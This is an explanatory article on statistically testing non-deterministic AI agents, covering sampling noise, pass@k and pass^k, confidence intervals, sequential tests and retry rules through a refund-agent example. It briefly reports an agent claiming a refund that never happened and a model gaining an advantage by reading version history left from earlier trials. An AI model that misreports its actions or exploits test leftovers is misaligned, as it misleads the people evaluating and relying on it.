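# Testing non-deterministic AI agents and the reliability of model-graded judging

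## What an agent test consists of and why repeated runs differ

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece (a token) at a time, picking each from a list of candidates with probabilities attached. An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it call tools and act over several steps, such as looking up an order, changing a database record and sending an email. Companies now use agents for customer service, programming and research, and they test them like other software. Ordinary software tests assume that the same input gives the same output, but an agent can pass a test and later fail it with no change to its code. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) compare this to what programmers call "flaky" tests, which can pass or fail when the program hasn't changed. They point out that when such a test fails, the developer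 may be unable to tell whether the cause is a defect, an unlucky sample or a fault in the environment.

### The parts of a test

A frustrated customer asks an online shop's customer-service agent for a refund. The agent may refund up to $100, and only after verifying the customer's identity. This example follows one in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Most of the vocabulary below also comes from that guide.

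The agent harness is the software around the model. It passes the customer's messages to the model, carries out the tool calls that the model requests and returns the results. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and harness together. A task is one test case with defined inputs and success criteria. For example, a task might involve a customer who can prove her identity and whose $60 kettle arrived broken. A trial is one attempt by the agent at a task. The transcript is the full record of the trial, including every message and tool call, and the outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. A suite is a collection of tasks with a common aim (refunds, cancellations, complaints that need a human).

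An agent's transcript can disagree with the actual outcome. The last message may read "I have refunded your $60" while the shop's database holds no refund. The payment tool may have timed out, or the model may never have called it. Searching the transcript for the word "refunded" would pass this trial, while querying the database would fail it. An agent can also issue the refund but skip the identity check, which only the transcript would show. Anthropic's sample test for the refund case therefore checks both. The database must show a processed refund and a resolved ticket, and the transcript must show calls to the identity, refund and confirmation tools, with the refund at $100 or less. The test also caps the conversation at ten turns and includes criteria for the agent's manner, such as whether it showed empathy.

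A grader is the code, person or model that scores a trial. Code can query the database, but it cannot easily recognise empathy. To grade a statement such as "the agent showed empathy", teams use either a person or a judge, which is a second language model that reads the transcript and marks the statement true or false. The judge usually comes from an outside provider, and a newer version may mark the same transcript differently. The agent's score can therefore change when only the judge has changed, which makes a score hard to interpret unless the judge's version is reported with it.

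### Sampling and temperature

Some of the variation is deliberate. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and at 0 it always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. A different token may change only the phrasing of a single answer, but in an agent it becomes part of the input to every later step, so a small early difference can lead to a different tool call, result and ending.

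Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). They ran programming agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that automated tests can check, and repeated every configuration ten times, for 60,000 trials in all. A configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of its ten runs was used. One pair of runs shows how such differences arise. In both, the agent had to add a method to a class called Paginator and began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. It then continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, the agent searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while in the second it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

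Not every difference between runs is a problem. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, ten times each, at temperature 1. The simulated tools always returned the same answer to the same call, so any difference had to come from the model. The sequence of tools stayed fairly stable (0.87 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1), the arguments passed to them less so (0.69), and fewer than 5% of final messages matched word for word. Where the tool sequence was stable, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where it was not. Variation in the arguments showed no such link to failure. For the refund agent, this suggests that testers should accept different wordings of an apology but treat a run that leaves out the identity tool as a serious concern. The finding about arguments applies less well to this agent, because the arguments in the study varied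 mostly in things like search phrases and date formats, while the refund agent's arguments include the refund amount.

Running all tests at temperature 0 to make the results more repeatable can change the agent. One model in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the issues at its recommended temperature of 1 and only 20.4% at 0, so a test at 0 would have measured an agent that nobody deploys. Some models also no longer let developers change the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, notes in its documentation that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting, and developers in the forum thread *GPT-5 models* report, quoting an error message, that only the default of 1 is valid. In another thread, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, users report that the seed, a number meant to make random draws repeatable, is being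 dropped too, and add that it never guaranteed identical outputs.

Setting the temperature to 0, where that option is available, does not make runs identical, and the Paginator pair differed at that setting. Across Bjarnason and colleagues' configurations, scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the recommended settings, although runs diverged later, typically at the 56th token instead of the 5th for DeepSWE-preview. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) found that two models acting as clinical agents differed more often in the medical orders they placed at higher temperatures. The two results are compatible because the first concerns the overall pass rate and the second concerns the actions in each trial. Neither explains why runs differ at temperature 0, where greedy decoding involves no random draw.

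### Rounding and batching

Repeated runs can differ because computers store decimal numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A language model adds many numbers to produce each token. The rounding usually makes no difference, but it can reverse the order of two candidate tokens that are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%.

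*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that the order of addition changes between identical requests mainly because the batch size varies. A provider processes requests from many customers together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the routines split their sums differently for different sizes. Yuan and colleagues pointed instead to the many parallel threads on a graphics processor, whose scheduling can vary. However, repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data a thousand times gives exactly the same bits. The server would also give the same output for the same complete set of requests, but no single customer controls that set.

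The lab tested this by asking an open model from the Qwen family to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature 0, and got 80 different responses. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". When the lab used routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all thousand responses were identical. These routines were slower, taking 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, a widely available program for serving models.

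Hardware adds to the effect. Yuan and colleagues ran models with greedy decoding under twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With the common 16-bit format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. A team that hosts its own model can therefore remove most of this noise if it accepts slower runs, but a team that buys access from a provider cannot, and its tests should not rely on exact repetition. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists test suites and model judges among the many practices that still rely on it.

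### Tools, web pages and simulated users

Agents also act on a world that changes. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a bag under a certain price, and checks agents' claims against the cited web pages as they stand on the day of grading. When one fixed set of answers was graded again later, the mean score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30, because prices, review counts and availability had changed. Fresh runs a month apart showed no systematic decline. Tasks also go out of date. *RMSWeb* (2026) had to discard 55 of the 643 tasks in WebVoyager, a benchmark on live websites, because new dates could not repair them. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) lists the tester's location and the hour of the run as further confounders.

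Tools also change over time, and the changes are harder to notice. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same queries to 59 tools on public servers and repeated them a day later. Four tools had changed by more than their usual variation, though three of those belonged to a weather service, where change is expected. Three other tools behaved differently after their servers were reinstalled, even at the recorded version numbers. The refund agent's test can also go out of date. If the shop accepts returns for 30 days and the test uses a real order date, the correct answer eventually changes from "refund" to "refuse", and a good agent starts to fail because the test still expects a refund.

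In most automated tests, a language model also plays the customer, following private instructions, and the choice of model affects the agent's score. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept the agent fixed and had seven different models play the customer in 375 service tasks. The agent's average reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796, but each task was run only once per simulated customer, so some of that gap is run-to-run noise. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used three runs each, and an agent's success rate on retail tasks was still 67.0% with one version of a company's model as the customer and 75.9% with another. The results in *AppWorld-UL* (2026) are more reassuring. The standard deviation across simulated users was 2.2 points, and a manual review found 4 wrong replies in 312, though the same agent's scores still differed by 5.3 points between two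 of the simulated users.

The pass rate can also fail to show what went wrong. The most common fault Jain and Sandhu found was a simulated customer who gives out information before the agent asks for it, such as a name and phone number in the opening message. This barely changed how often the agent succeeded, but successful agents made about one fewer tool call. In the refund test, such a customer could remove part of the identity check that the task is meant to test.

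### Computing resources

The machine that runs the test also affects the results. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a benchmark of technical command-line tasks, each run in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processing power. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, Anthropic ran the benchmark at six resource settings with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. At the strictest setting, each container got exactly the recommended resources, and the system killed it as soon as it used more, even for a brief spike in memory. The loosest setting had no limit. From the strictest setting to the loosest, infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

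Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain in success. Up to about three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell to 2.1% but success did not change significantly (p = 0.40), because most of the trials that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that point, success rose by almost 4 percentage points while errors fell by only another 1.6, because the agent could now use approaches that tighter limits had ruled out. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, which under tight limits uses up the memory before they start writing the solution. Others do the mathematics from scratch and need little memory. A memory limit therefore favours some approaches over others, and two teams with different limits are in effect running different tests.

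The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, raising memory to five times the baseline increased the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups match. It also says pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but it has not measured this. Memory is unlikely to affect a refund agent's results much, but a slow payment service and a strict time limit might.

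### What to measure and what to remove

If the refund agent skips the identity check in one conversation out of twenty, customers will encounter the same behaviour, so the test should measure it with repeated trials and figures such as pass^k, the probability that all of k trials succeed. But if a trial fails because an earlier one already refunded the same order, the failure gives no information about the agent, and the team should remove its cause. Anthropic recommends a clean environment for every trial, partly because leftovers can also inflate an agent's results. In some internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by reading the version history from previous trials.

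*ContractBench* (2026) limits variation between runs by using a simulated clock, seeded randomness and fixed model versions. Most of the remaining disagreement between runs was in eight tasks, many of which had tight time or rate limits. The other 25 tasks were essentially deterministic. *DynSTEER* (2026) counted a container that would not load as an infrastructure failure and excluded the affected comparison. This is fair to the agent, but it reduced a sample of 100 programming tasks to 39.

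Some sources fall between the two groups. The team can't control rounding noise from a provider's batches, but customers are exposed to it too, so it makes sense to measure it with the rest of the agent's behaviour. Using a single fixed customer model makes scores comparable from week to week, but it tests the agent against only one set of habits. A few different models would represent real customers better. Memory and time limits should match those in live use.

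The causes of variation can be hard to separate in practice. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) ran an unchanged financial research agent seven times on 18 questions, and it met between 105 and 123 of 149 criteria. The grader probably didn't cause the variation, since the judge's three votes on each criterion disagreed in only 12 of 1,043 cases. But the agent searched the live web, so changes on the web may explain some of it. The agent also repeatedly opened a company's filing for the wrong financial period. It made this mistake for Amazon in six of the seven runs, so almost any single run would have revealed it, but for three other companies the mistake appeared in only some runs.

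## Measuring success over repeated trials

Suppose the refund agent resolves the broken-kettle task in seven trials out of ten. Two measures of its performance are pass@k, the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k succeed. At k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate, which is 70% here. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

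To estimate them, a team runs n trials, counts the c successes, and works out what would happen if it drew k of the n trials at random. C(n, k) stands for the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of these selections, C(c, k) contain only successes and C(n − c, k) contain only failures, so:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With n = 10, c = 7 and k = 3, there are 120 possible selections. Thirty-five contain only successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 0.29. One contains only failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 0.99. The simpler method of cubing the observed rate gives 0.7³, or 0.34, and overestimates pass^3 on average. The formulas above are unbiased but need at least k trials.

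For a whole suite, the team computes pass^k or pass@k for each task and then averages the results, since averaging the success rates first gives a different answer. Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, which gives 0.75³, or about 42%, for three trials. This assumes that every task has the same 75% success rate. If the agent always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest, pass^3 is 75%. Real suites fall in between. One of the programming agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of issues on an average attempt. If all issues had been equally hard for it, pass^5 would have been 0.5% and pass@5 88%. The measured values were 15.5% and 52.9%, because the agent solved some issues nearly every time and others almost never.

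### Choosing between the two

The choice depends on what happens to a failed attempt. pass@k suits a product that can make several attempts and recognise a good one, such as a programming tool that writes five patches and keeps the one that passes the tests. pass^k suits an agent that deals with customers, since each customer gets one attempt and one customer's good result doesn't make up for another's bad one. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) also advises teams to pick the measure whose failures resemble those in live use, and notes that either can be calculated from the same k trials. For the refund agent, that measure is pass^k. pass@k is still useful for finding faulty tests. According to Anthropic, when a strong model never succeeds in a hundred trials, the task is more likely broken than too hard.

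The two measures can be far apart even for recent models. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes 160 accounting tasks that each model attempted eight times. Muse Spark 1.1 had the best pass@8, at 21.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the best pass^8, at 2.6%. A company that wants a draft for an accountant to check might care about pass@8, but one that wants an agent to close its books unsupervised needs pass^8.

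### The τ-bench family

pass^k comes from customer-service testing. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed it together with a benchmark (τ is the Greek letter tau) in which an agent helps simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The grader compares the final database with the one correct result and checks that the agent's replies contain the required information. The tools behave identically in every trial, so all the variation comes from the models playing the agent and the customer. GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks in a single trial, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

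Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, has since extended the benchmark twice. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added technical support for a telephone company, where the customer also has tools and the agent must guide the customer in using them. *τ³-Bench*, released in 2026, added voice calls and a banking domain, and corrected faulty tasks in the older domains. Scores from before and after those corrections are therefore not strictly comparable.

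Banking is the hardest of the text-based domains. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes 97 tasks that require an agent to search 698 internal documents, some of which mention tools that the agent can't otherwise discover. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, the best model at launch in March 2026, GPT-5.2, had a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. Reliability improved faster than the single-trial score, with pass^4 rising from 36% of pass^1 to 55%. On the older domains, leading models now routinely exceed 80% in a single trial.

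By December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' independent ranking, the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, with a score of 51.3%. Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 were less than a point behind, too close to rank the three models with 97 tasks. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, so its setup may explain part of the difference from Sierra's figures.

### Uncertainty and repeated trials

If the refund agent passes 45 of 50 independent trials, its observed success rate is 90%, but its true rate may be higher or lower. The standard error measures how far the observed rate typically differs from the true rate by chance. For a pass rate p from n independent trials, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), here 4.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate, from 82% to 98%. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of such intervals would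 contain the true rate. The simple formula fails near 100%, where many regression suites operate. For 50 passes out of 50, it gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval avoids this problem and runs from 93% to 100% for 50 out of 50, and from 79% to 96% for 45 out of 50.

These formulas assume independent results, and repeated trials of one task are not independent evidence about other tasks. A hundred trials with the broken kettle give a precise estimate of the agent's success rate on that task, but little information about how it would handle a customer whose parcel never arrived. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score into variance from the choice of tasks and variance from chance within each task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise. Running more trials of the same tasks reduces only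 prediction noise.

In an example, Miller assumes that the agent's success rates on different tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Running each task twice then cuts the total variance by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. On the same assumption, a suite of 20 tasks with ten trials each has a standard error of 7.1 points. A team that treated its 200 results as independent would compute 3.5 points, half the correct figure. It would need 200 different tasks, run once each, to reduce the standard error to 3.5 points.

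Clustered standard errors account for the correlation between results from the same task. The calculation starts with the ordinary variance. For every pair of results from the same task, it multiplies the two results' deviations from the overall mean and adds the product. If results for the same task tend to agree, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the results always agree, each task counts as a single observation, and if they are unrelated, the correction is close to zero. When every task has the same number of trials, averaging each task's trials and computing the standard error from those averages gives nearly the same result. The Python library *evalci* (2026) includes clustered errors for repeated samples.

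Tasks can also form clusters. When Miller treated questions about the same passage in a reading test as a cluster, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Ten refund tasks that differ only in the product's name would also need to be treated as a cluster.

Whether an uncertainty estimate should include data noise depends on the claim. "The agent handles refunds well" covers requests outside the suite, so the estimate must include data noise. For "The new version does worse on these 20 tasks", the estimate only needs to include prediction noise, because the claim is limited to those tasks.

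Lowering the temperature changes the agent's behaviour, and it is also a poor way to reduce prediction noise. In another of Miller's examples, the model answers true-or-false questions and its success rates are again evenly spread. At temperature 0, each rate becomes either 0 or 100%, which triples the variance between questions, and repeated trials can't reduce that variance.

### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

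A team that compares two versions of an agent should run both on the same tasks and subtract the scores task by task. A hard task lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out. The standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

where SE_A and SE_B are the two versions' standard errors and r is the correlation between their task scores. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular tests. Two versions of one agent probably agree at least as closely. With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but the formula yields one half.)

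Repeated trials and pairing work well together. With 200 tasks, evenly spread success rates and a correlation of 0.5, one trial per task and version is enough to reliably detect a difference of about 13 percentage points. Running ten trials lowers that to about 7 points but takes ten times as many runs.

### How many trials a regression decision needs

Suppose the refund agent has a 90% success rate and the team wants to notice if a new version falls to 80%. Ten trials of each version are too few to detect the drop reliably. An agent with an 80% success rate has a 38% chance of passing at least nine of ten trials, and one with a 90% rate has a 26% chance of passing eight or fewer.

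To choose a sample size, the team sets two error limits. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of declaring a difference when none exists. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. On the normal curve these correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84. The number of independent trials per version is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

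or about 200. A team that looks only for declines can replace 1.96 with 1.645 and needs about 155. Smaller declines cost much more: distinguishing 90% from 85% takes about 680 trials per version. Large ones are cheap, since 90% against 50% takes about 17. This is why Anthropic can recommend starting with 20 to 50 tasks, at a stage when most changes to an agent have large effects. It also explains Bjarnason and colleagues' warning that a gain of two or three points from a single run may be noise.

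Testing many tasks separately makes false alarms more likely. If a team tests 50 tasks at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92% when the tests are independent. Holm's correction, which *evalci* offers, sorts the results by p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing had changed). The smallest p-value must be below 5% divided by 50, the next below 5% divided by 49, and so on until a p-value exceeds its limit. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but makes it harder to detect a decline in a single task.

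### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

A fixed sample of 200 trials is wasteful if the new version fails the first eight. But running an ordinary significance test after every trial and stopping at the first significant result raises the false alarm rate far above 5%, because each test is another chance for a fluke. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, controls the error rates while allowing a check after every trial.

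The team first states two pass rates to choose between, here 90% (healthy) and 80% (worse). It keeps a running score that starts at zero, and after each trial it adds the natural logarithm of the ratio of that result's probability at 80% to its probability at 90%. A pass adds ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.118, and a failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or +0.693, so one failure offsets almost six passes.

With both error limits at 5%, testing stops when the score reaches ±ln(0.95/0.05) = ±ln 19, or ±2.944. At −2.944 the team accepts that the agent is healthy, and at +2.944 it concludes that the agent has declined. The fastest way to reach the lower limit is 25 straight passes, and the fastest way to reach the upper limit is 5 straight failures. If the agent passes ten trials and then fails one, the score rises from −1.178 to −0.485, and the agent needs 21 more straight passes to reach the lower limit, for a total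 of 32 trials.

On average, the test needs about 72 trials if the true rate is 90% and 60 if it is 80%. A fixed sample with the same error limits would need about 133. The test takes longest when the true rate is in between, averaging a little over 100 trials at 85%. These figures aren't directly comparable to the 200 trials per version above, because this test compares one version with two rates fixed in advance, while the earlier calculation compares two versions whose rates are both unknown.

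The method also assumes that trials are independent and that the success rate stays constant. The error limits no longer hold if a provider replaces the model during the test or returns stored answers to repeated requests. The team should also draw tasks at random, because if the 25 easiest tasks come first, the agent may be accepted before it reaches a hard one.

### AgentAssay

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a technical report from March, presents a tool for testing agents that combines several of these methods. The tool computes a Wilson interval for the agent's success rate and compares it with a threshold set by the team. The verdict is Pass if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, Fail if the whole interval is below it, and Inconclusive otherwise. With a threshold of 85%, an agent that passes 90% of its trials gets Inconclusive after 50 or 100 trials but Pass after 200, when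 the interval's lower end just clears 85%.

When the tool compares two versions, it reports a regression only if the difference is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum the team has chosen. It counts a non-significant difference as a Pass only if the test had enough power to detect a decline of that size. This second rule prevents a team from running five trials, finding no significant difference and concluding that the new version is safe.

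Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models on shopping, customer-support and programming scenarios, at a total cost of $227. In the main comparison, a fixed test used 100 trials per check and the sequential test used 22, or 78% fewer. However, every trial in that comparison passed, so the sequential test always stopped at the earliest possible point. An agent that fails occasionally would need more trials, so the 78% reduction is best read as applying to agents that almost never fail. In the refund example, the test can accept an agent after 25 trials at the earliest, but it needs 72 on average for a healthy agent with a 90% success rate.

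The tool also turns each transcript into a "fingerprint", a list of numbers such as how often the agent called each tool, how many steps it took and how much it cost. A statistical test then compares the fingerprints of two sets of trials. Bhardwaj reports that this test detected behavioural changes with a power of 86%, while tests based on passes and failures had a power of zero. But the success rate was 100% throughout, so there was no decline for the pass/fail tests to detect. Fingerprints may well give early warning when an agent starts using different tools, but the experiments don't show whether the changes they detected would matter to a user. Experiments with deliberately weakened agents, which could settle this, were still in preparation.

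The report's largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analysing stored transcripts instead of running new trials. Stored transcripts can show whether past conversations broke a rule, but not whether a new version has become worse, because no transcripts of that version exist yet. Bhardwaj also states this limit. The three verdicts and the sequential test are well-founded methods regardless of the experimental results, but the savings on realistic agents have not been measured.

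### Rerunning failed tests

Many teams deal with unreliable tests by rerunning a failed test and accepting it if it passes. The blog post *Building an internal agent* describes agent tests that its author's company runs on every proposed code change. The results are clear when all tests pass or all fail, but most runs fall in between. The author, "embarrassed to say it out loud", considers accepting a test that passes at least once in three tries, so that the tests could block faulty changes.

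That rule replaces the agent's success rate with its pass@3. An agent with a 90% success rate passes within three tries 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.1³), and one with an 80% rate does so 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³), so a 10-point drop in success rate lowers pass@3 by only 0.7 points. The table shows the effect on a suite of 20 tasks, assuming independent trials and the same success rate on every task.

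| Success rate per trial | One task passes within three tries | All 20 tasks pass, one try each | All 20 tasks pass, up to three tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 12% | 98% |
| 80% | 99.2% | 1% | 85% |
| 50% | 87.5% | under 0.1% | 7% |

If each of 20 tests allows three tries, a version that fails twice as many customers as before still passes all 20 tests 85% of the time. With unlimited retries, any agent that can succeed at all will eventually pass. Retries also hide the decline, which the first attempts alone would have shown as about 16 passes out of 20 instead of 18.

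The table also shows why teams use retries. If a healthy agent has a 90% success rate on each task, a suite that requires every task to pass on the first try would block it 88% of the time, and developers would soon ignore the suite. Retries make more sense for a regression suite, where Anthropic recommends a success rate near 100%. With 50 tasks that each pass 99% of the time, the suite would block a healthy version about 40% of the time without retries and about 0.5% of the time with one retry per failed task. A completely broken task would still fail both tries. Retries often miss partial declines, though, because a task that has fallen to an 80% success rate still passes within two tries 96% of the time.

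A retry is also reasonable when the trial was invalid, for example because the test database never started. The team should define such cases in advance and use logs to confirm them. Otherwise, it may class any unwelcome failure as a technical fault.

For other failures, a team can keep the retries but change how it counts them. It can set a maximum number of tries, record every attempt and track the success rate of first attempts over time. Alternatively, it can treat each rerun as another trial in a sequential test, where a later pass offsets only about a sixth of a failure. Some failures should block a release even if every rerun passes, such as the refund agent paying out once without checking the customer's identity.

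## Layers of tests, from single functions to live use

Repeated trials are expensive. In Bhardwaj's example, a suite of 50 scenarios with 100 trials each needs 5,000 agent runs for every check. Some teams deploy new code several times a day. Teams therefore test what they can without running the agent and save full runs for behaviour they can't test any other way.

### What each layer can catch

Unit tests cover one function at a time. For the refund agent, a unit test might confirm that the refund tool rejects an amount of $150, or that a parser reads an order date correctly. Unit tests take the least compute, run in milliseconds, give the same result every time and show which function is broken. They can't show whether the agent will call the refund tool at the right moment.

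Integration tests check how components work together. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) notes that many faults arise as data passes between parts of a system, not within one part. For example, a payment tool may time out just after paying, and the harness may then retry and pay the customer twice. A test can reproduce this with a mock model, a stand-in that returns scripted replies. But because the tester writes the replies, the test can't show what the real model would do.

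In a full run, the real model and harness work in a sandbox, a copy of the shop's systems where refunds move no money. Here the model makes its own decisions, so the test can show an agent skipping the identity check because a customer sounds upset. Full runs are slow, and their failures can be hard to trace. Huo and colleagues describe how a wrong decision at step 7 may not become visible until step 50.

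Only live use involves real customers, who make requests that no tester imagined. The team can monitor every refund and have people read a sample of transcripts, but it learns of each failure after a customer has experienced it. Anthropic notes that complaints are sparse and lean towards severe problems, and a customer who wrongly received a refund is unlikely to complain.

### The test pyramid

The test pyramid is a guideline for dividing effort between layers. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes it as calling for many unit tests, fewer integration tests and only a few tests of the whole system. Each layer runs only if the one below it passes, so a simple coding mistake shows up in seconds instead of after an hour of full runs.

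The pyramid suits agents less well than ordinary programs. An ordinary program's behaviour follows largely from its parts, so thousands of passing unit tests justify some confidence. But every tool in the refund agent can work correctly while the agent refunds the wrong people. That error shows up only in full runs, the smallest layer of the pyramid.

Kohl and colleagues, who work at BMW and Amazon Web Services, respond by moving more tests down the pyramid. Their method records each step of a run, replaces the model with a mock and checks the record automatically. This makes faults in the harness easier to find, but it doesn't test the model's decisions. *Testing Pyramid for AI Agents*, from the payments company Block, instead orders the layers by how much uncertainty the team tolerates. Deterministic code is at the bottom, followed by replayed recordings of real sessions and then repeated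 benchmark runs, in which a regression means a lower success rate, not merely a different output. At the top, a judge scores subjective quality three times and the majority decides.

Another option is a small test of one behaviour with the real model. In an example from *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), the agent gets a question about the weather, and the test checks that it called the web search tool. Such a test costs less to run than a long task, and its failures are easier to diagnose. The sources differ on how much of the agent's path these tests should check. Block checks the sequence of tool calls, while Anthropic warns that this often fails agents that find another valid route. It seems best to check the sequence only where the business requires one. The refund agent must verify identity before paying, but it can look up the purchase and the returns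 policy in either order.

### Capability and regression suites

Full runs serve two purposes, and each needs its own tasks. A capability suite measures what the agent can do and should start with a low pass rate to leave room for improvement. A regression suite checks that the agent still handles what it handled before and should pass nearly 100% of the time. Combining the two into one score could hide regressions, since gains on ten hard tasks would offset losses on ten easy ones.

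Suppose a customer paid for two items partly with a gift card and returns one of them. The agent splits the refund correctly in 30% of trials, so the task belongs in the capability suite. After the team improves the prompt and the refund tool, the success rate rises to about 99%. The task then "graduates" (Anthropic's term) to the regression suite.

Gemini CLI's *Behavioral Evaluations & EDK Guide* tells contributors to Google's command-line agent to run a new test at least three times and label it "usually passes". They change the label to "always passes" only after nightly runs show that the test is stable. Three runs alone would be too few, since a task with a 70% success rate passes three in a row 34% of the time. A month of nightly runs with three trials each gives 90 trials. If all 90 pass, the team can rule out a success rate below about 97% with 95% confidence.

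A low capability score can also come from a faulty test. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research. It scored 95% after the company fixed grading errors and ambiguous tasks and used a less restrictive harness.

Easy tasks can still be informative if a team measures more than success. VS Code's *What 50,000 Runs of a 5-Line Eval Taught Us* (2026) describes a task that only requires creating a file containing the word "HELLO". All models pass it most of the time. The direct solution takes one tool call and about 50 tokens of output, so the VS Code team measured how often each model chose it over unnecessary planning and searching. Similarly, a refund agent could pass every regression task while taking twice as many turns as before.

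### A schedule for the refund agent

Suppose the shop's team has 300 unit and integration tests, 50 regression tasks and 30 capability tasks. The limits below assume that trials are independent and that a healthy agent passes each regression task 99% of the time.

| When | What runs | Trials | What blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every code change | Unit and integration tests with a mock model | 300 tests, once each | Any failure |
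| Every change to the prompt, tool descriptions or model | The same tests, plus the regression suite | 50 (one per task) | Three or more failed trials |
| Every night | Regression and capability suites | 150 and 90 (three per task) | Five or more failed regression trials halt releases; capability scores block nothing |
| Before a release | Regression suite, plus staff trying to break the agent | 500 (ten per task) | Three failures on one task, or 11 in total |
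| After a release | Database checks on every refund; people read 50 random transcripts a week | Real conversations | One invalid refund returns the shop to the old version |

At every stage, one refund above $100 or without an identity check also blocks the change or release.

Block does not test code changes with live models, because such tests are too slow, expensive and unreliable. That is reasonable for most code, but a mock model returns the same replies whatever the prompt contains. If someone deleted the instruction to verify identity, all 300 tests would still pass. Changes to the prompt should therefore be tested with the real model.

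Mullen and Gunderman advise against blocking a change on a single noisy result and prefer to use the pass rate across a batch. The limits in the table follow this advice by counting failures across the suite. With 50 trials, a healthy version reaches the limit of three failures 1.4% of the time, and a version with a 90% success rate reaches it 89% of the time. A version whose success rate has declined to 95% reaches it only 46% of the time. The nightly run detects that decline 87% of the time, with a false alarm on about 2% of nights.

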